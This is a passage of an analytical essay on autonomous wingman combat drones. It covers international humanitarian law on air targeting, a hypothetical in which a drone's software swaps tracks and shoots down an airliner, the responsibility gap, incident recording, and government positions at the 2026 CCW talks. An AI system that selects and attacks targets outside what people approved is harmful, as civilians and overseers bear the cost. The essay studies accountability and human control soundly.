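| Aircrew under parachutes | Orders no attack on them | Restrict repeat shots at falling aircraft | Recognise a track that is falling |
| Legal review | None | The state's lawyers review the weapon before use and after major changes | Provide test data |

The drone contributes calculations, and the pilot may rely on them only if someone has shown that they are reliable in conditions like those of the mission.

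### Is air combat an easier case?

Supporters of autonomy often say it is better suited to air combat than to ground combat, because the targets are military machines and few civilians are nearby. The American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made a similar argument in 2013 about tanks in remote deserts and warships far from shipping lanes.

The ICRC's analysis supports part of this argument. It calls fighter jets, tanks and warships military objectives "by nature" and considers them less risky targets for autonomous weapons than objects whose status depends on their use. A lorry carrying soldiers may be carrying refugees a few hours later, but a fighter doesn't become civilian in the minute between approval and impact. Existing autonomous weapons also mostly attack missiles, radars and ships, generally where there are no civilians. Unlike wingman drones, though, many of these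 weapons are fixed in place and almost all have a human supervisor.

So air combat is probably easier than attacking people or vehicles in a town. But it may not be easy enough for a drone to select its own targets, and each group at risk poses a different problem.

Commanders can't assume that the airspace over a war is empty just because airlines ought to avoid it. On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Dutch investigators found that 160 airliners had crossed the area that day before the authorities closed the airspace.

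Targeting software needs to identify which country a military aircraft belongs to, as well as its type. More than 20 countries fly the F-16, and shooting down one that belongs to a neutral country brings no lawful military advantage and may be an illegal use of force against that country.

The law is even less help with friendly aircraft, because its rules on attacks protect civilians and the enemy's wounded or surrendering forces, and seldom cover an attacker's mistakes against its own side. A drone could comply with every rule of distinction and still pose more risk to friendly aircraft than the air force flying it would accept.

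The assessment has to include people on the ground, because falling wreckage can kill them. Suppose a missile hits a fighter flying level at 300 metres per second at an altitude of 10 kilometres. If air resistance is ignored, the pieces take √(2 × 10,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 45 seconds to fall and travel about 13.5 kilometres forward. Air resistance shortens the distance for most pieces, but the attacker still needs to know what lies under several kilometres of the target's path. Software could check this instantly on a population map. A person has to judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive, which depends on what the enemy fighter was about to do.

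The enemy crew are combatants, so an attacker may kill them in their aircraft. Beyond visual range, neither a human pilot nor a drone can see a crew trying to surrender, so using a drone makes little difference before the first hit. After that hit, the drone might fire again if its software mistook a falling aircraft for a diving one, which could endanger crew who had just ejected. The rule against attacking parachutists prohibits targeting them but doesn't cover every accidental injury. A commander who knew about this fault would still have a duty to deal with it.

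### Would software make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that software could obey these rules better than frightened people. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has made this case since the 2000s, points out that a machine doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait for better identification where a pilot might shoot first. It also doesn't get angry or tired. Arkin gives the USS Vincennes as an example of "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect.

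Russia made a shorter version of the argument in September 2026. Its delegate said, without giving evidence, that such weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm of their use, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The argument about self-preservation is strong for wingman drones. A drone can fly closer to an unknown aircraft and hold its fire, and if the aircraft turns out to be hostile, no pilot dies. But the air force has to program the drone to wait and accept that some drones will be lost. Ordering it to fire early, to save a drone that costs tens of millions of dollars, would remove this advantage.

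No published test has compared how often pilots and software attack the wrong aircraft beyond visual range. If one showed that software made fewer mistakes, attackers' legal duty to take feasible precautions could be a reason to use it. That would support giving the pilot the software's assessment and letting the software block a bad shot, but not necessarily removing the pilot, because the two together might do better than either alone.

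### Following one wrongful shot

Suppose a pilot approves a drone's attack on four enemy fighters over the sea. Ten seconds later, an airliner crosses behind them, and the drone's computer swaps the airliner's track with a fighter's. The drone selects the airliner as its target and fires, killing 180 people. The pilot's screen showed four hostile symbols throughout. The commander had allowed attack orders to stay valid for 60 seconds, even near air routes. The software company and the officials who cleared the drone for service knew that it sometimes swapped tracks.

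A court would judge the pilot on the information available at the time. If nothing on the screen indicated the swap, the pilot probably committed no crime. If the pilot ignored a controller's warning of an approaching airliner, a military court could convict the pilot of neglecting a duty, which is much easier to prove than a war crime.

The commander chose the 60-second limit and allowed attacks near air routes, and would answer for that decision itself, not under the doctrine of command responsibility. That doctrine applies to superiors who knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. Here no subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. The commander's decision might be defensible the first time, but prosecutors would have a far stronger case if the commander kept the same limits after learning of the accident.

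The officials' responsibility depends mainly on what they did about the known fault. US policy would treat this drone as semi-autonomous, so it wouldn't need senior review, but officials still had to accept its test results and complete the legal review. Approving a weapon with a documented risk and sensible limits on its use is an ordinary part of that job. Hiding the fault from commanders could be a crime under national law. For conduct between those extremes, the most likely penalty is the end of the official's career.

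Victims would struggle to sue the software company in the United States. The 1988 Supreme Court decision *Boyle v. United Technologies* generally shields a military contractor from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers the contractor knew about. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes' Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

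A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. It can owe an apology, compensation and a promise to fix the fault. But some governments argue that an honest and reasonable mistake in wartime doesn't break the law, which would leave no violation to compensate.

Past shootdowns of airliners suggest what might follow a wrongful shot. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. No court tried any of the ship's crew. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder for the downing of MH17, and in 2025 the UN's civil aviation body and the European Court of Human Rights both held Russia responsible. Russia denies responsibility, and none of the three men has gone to prison for the murders.

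### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had disclosed that the machine could attack the wrong target, and unfair to blame the commander who sent it, because the commander couldn't predict or control its choice. Holding the machine itself responsible would be meaningless, in his view, because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

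Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and that immunity rules protect both the military and its suppliers from most lawsuits.

One reply is that a person always decides to use the weapon. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people don't escape responsibility by using autonomous functions. The ICRC, which disagrees with the United States about much else, also says that a human always decides to launch. On this view, a commander who sends out a drone without understanding which aircraft it might attack is reckless, and courts know how to judge recklessness.

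This reply works well if the commander ignored a warning, but less well if the commander, the testers and the company were all reasonably careful and the drone still failed in a way none of them had foreseen. Human decisions can also lead to deaths for which nobody is convicted. When the two F-15s shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994, many small failures contributed to the deaths of 26 people. A military court acquitted the one officer it tried, and the Air Force dropped its charges against one of the pilots.

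State responsibility fills part of the gap, because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. Families would then not have to prove which line of software or which officer caused the death. However, payments from a treasury put little pressure on a particular commander, and an international court generally can't hear a case against a state that hasn't accepted its jurisdiction.

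The gap therefore exists, but its size depends on the order. A pilot who approves an attack on a particular group of aircraft has judged those aircraft and can explain the decision, but when a commander approves a class of target over a large area, the reasons for attacking any one aircraft may exist only inside the software.

### What investigators would need

In the airliner example, a recording that showed only "target hostile, attack approved, missile fired" would make the pilot look responsible for a tracking fault. Investigators would need enough data to reconstruct each step.

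| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Raw radar, infrared and radio data | What the sensors detected before software interpreted it |
| Track history, including merges and swaps | Whether the approved aircraft was the one the drone attacked |
| Every identification label, with its evidence and confidence | Why the software called the track hostile, and when |
| The exact order, its limits and its expiry time | What the pilot authorised |
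| A recording of the pilot's display and radio | What the pilot could have known |
| All messages sent and received, with times | Whether a warning or cancellation arrived before launch |
| Software version and settings | Whether a recent update caused the fault |
| Missile data after launch | Whether the missile found a different target by itself |
| Test reports and accepted risks | Who knew about the fault beforehand |

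The clocks on all the aircraft must agree closely. If they differ by two seconds, investigators may be unable to tell whether a cancellation arrived before or after the launch. The drone should send copies of the most important records to other aircraft, because the enemy may shoot it down. Jamming would interrupt these transmissions, so the drone also needs a recorder that can survive a crash.

With a learned agent, investigators would have to keep the exact software so they could rerun its decisions, as testers do. They also need to be independent of the unit and the company involved. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft says states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may break the law. With an internal mechanism, however, the air force would be investigating itself, and secrecy could keep even an allied government from seeing the data.

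### What governments mean by human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Supporters of the idea usually mean that a person understands the weapon and the situation, decides on particular attacks, and can intervene. They disagree about how much of this must happen during the attack. To apply the idea to a wingman drone, a government has to decide whether it would accept an order that names a type of aircraft and an area, with no person approving each target.

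Human Rights Watch would accept the least autonomy. It wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force and bans both weapons that can't meet this standard and autonomous weapons that target people. An order to attack targets in a named area would be hard to defend under that rule unless a person could still judge each attack.

The ICRC might allow the order within tight limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use for other autonomous weapons, allow them only where civilians are absent, and require effective human supervision with the ability to intervene. A drone over empty ocean might meet these conditions, but one that is jammed or near a busy air route would not. The requirement to explain the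 weapon's behaviour could also exclude target-recognition software whose errors nobody can explain, which would be a serious obstacle to using machine-learning systems.

The United States rejects human control as a general legal requirement. In papers for the 2018 Geneva talks, it argued that the important thing is for a weapon to carry out the intentions of its commanders and operators, and that greater autonomy may sometimes do this better than manual control. On this view, an order covering a named area is acceptable in principle if people have exercised appropriate judgement beforehand.

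Britain's and Australia's positions fall between those of the ICRC and the United States, but closer to that of the United States. A 2022 British defence policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and says this could consist of setting the weapon's limits in advance. In a 2019 working paper, Australia described control as a system that runs from design and legal review through training to rules of engagement, so it doesn't depend entirely on any single approval. In 2023, both countries joined the United States and four others in proposing draft articles that would restate and apply existing law. Either country's position could allow the named-area order, subject to limits.

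China's position is less strict than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having five traits, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five traits to be banned, almost any wingman drone with a working off switch would fall outside the ban.

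Russia told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. This position would let any government declare its own drones compliant.

Türkiye, whose Kızılelma has already shot down a target jet, was more specific. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that the experts' text doesn't rule out autonomous functions within human-authorised limits, "including for self-protection and navigation". That is probably the clearest statement by any of these governments that a drone could act on advance approval. Self-protection could also cover a wide range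 of actions, as it could under the broadest reading of the US exemptions for defensive weapons.

### The UN talks

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, any of which can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the CCW expert group agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible agreement. Austria told the September meeting that "a few delegations" had forced important deletions at the last minute. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had already objected that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and had asked the group to restore that limit. The limit would matter less for a drone that hunts fighters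 than for one that might attack a civil aircraft the enemy was using for military purposes.

The treaty's review conference then met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

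About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led the organisers to cancel some formal sessions.

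The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Both descriptions are fair, because governments now have an agreed text to work from but the countries that oppose a treaty can block one again in 2028.

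Some observers therefore want the supporters to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the veto, and the resulting treaty might gradually make some uses of autonomy unacceptable. But it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, probably including several that are building wingman drones.

### How a two-tier treaty would treat a wingman drone

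Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft would ban inherently indiscriminate weapons and any use whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Its rules for other weapons would include limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. A person would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would have to deactivate itself. An attack order that expires automatically might satisfy this requirement when the data link fails.

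A drone that attacks only the aircraft its pilot names would fall outside both tiers. A drone ordered to attack a named flight probably would too. On 4 September the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The exclusion doesn't apply if the weapon chooses from a class of targets. US policy makes a very similar distinction between a flight of enemy aircraft and a type of aircraft.

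In den Bosch said the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of the purpose it was built for, whereas US policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by its intended use. A drone whose software could select targets by type, but whose pilots only ever approved named flights, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under US policy and as a lethal autonomous weapon under the group's definition. His explanation would influence how governments read the text, but it isn't part of the text and they could dispute it.

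An order limited to a named area would put the drone in the regulated tier. The air force would have to limit the area, time and number of shots enough for a person to anticipate the results. If it sent the drone to attack anything hostile without such limits, the use would probably fall under the ban.

The ICRC's stricter version would still allow attacks on enemy fighters. It would ban weapons whose "target profile" represents a person, but a fighter's radar signature represents an aircraft, even though someone is inside. The pilot would have no more protection from a drone than from another pilot. But the ICRC would also require that civilians be absent, which would keep the drone from selecting its own targets over most inhabited land and near open air routes.

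Other governments would struggle to check compliance. They could count the drones and measure their missiles, but the difference between approving a flight and approving an area may be a software setting. Sharing test methods and investigation reports would help a little. Türkiye has already said that the experts' text must not require anyone to share source code or training data.
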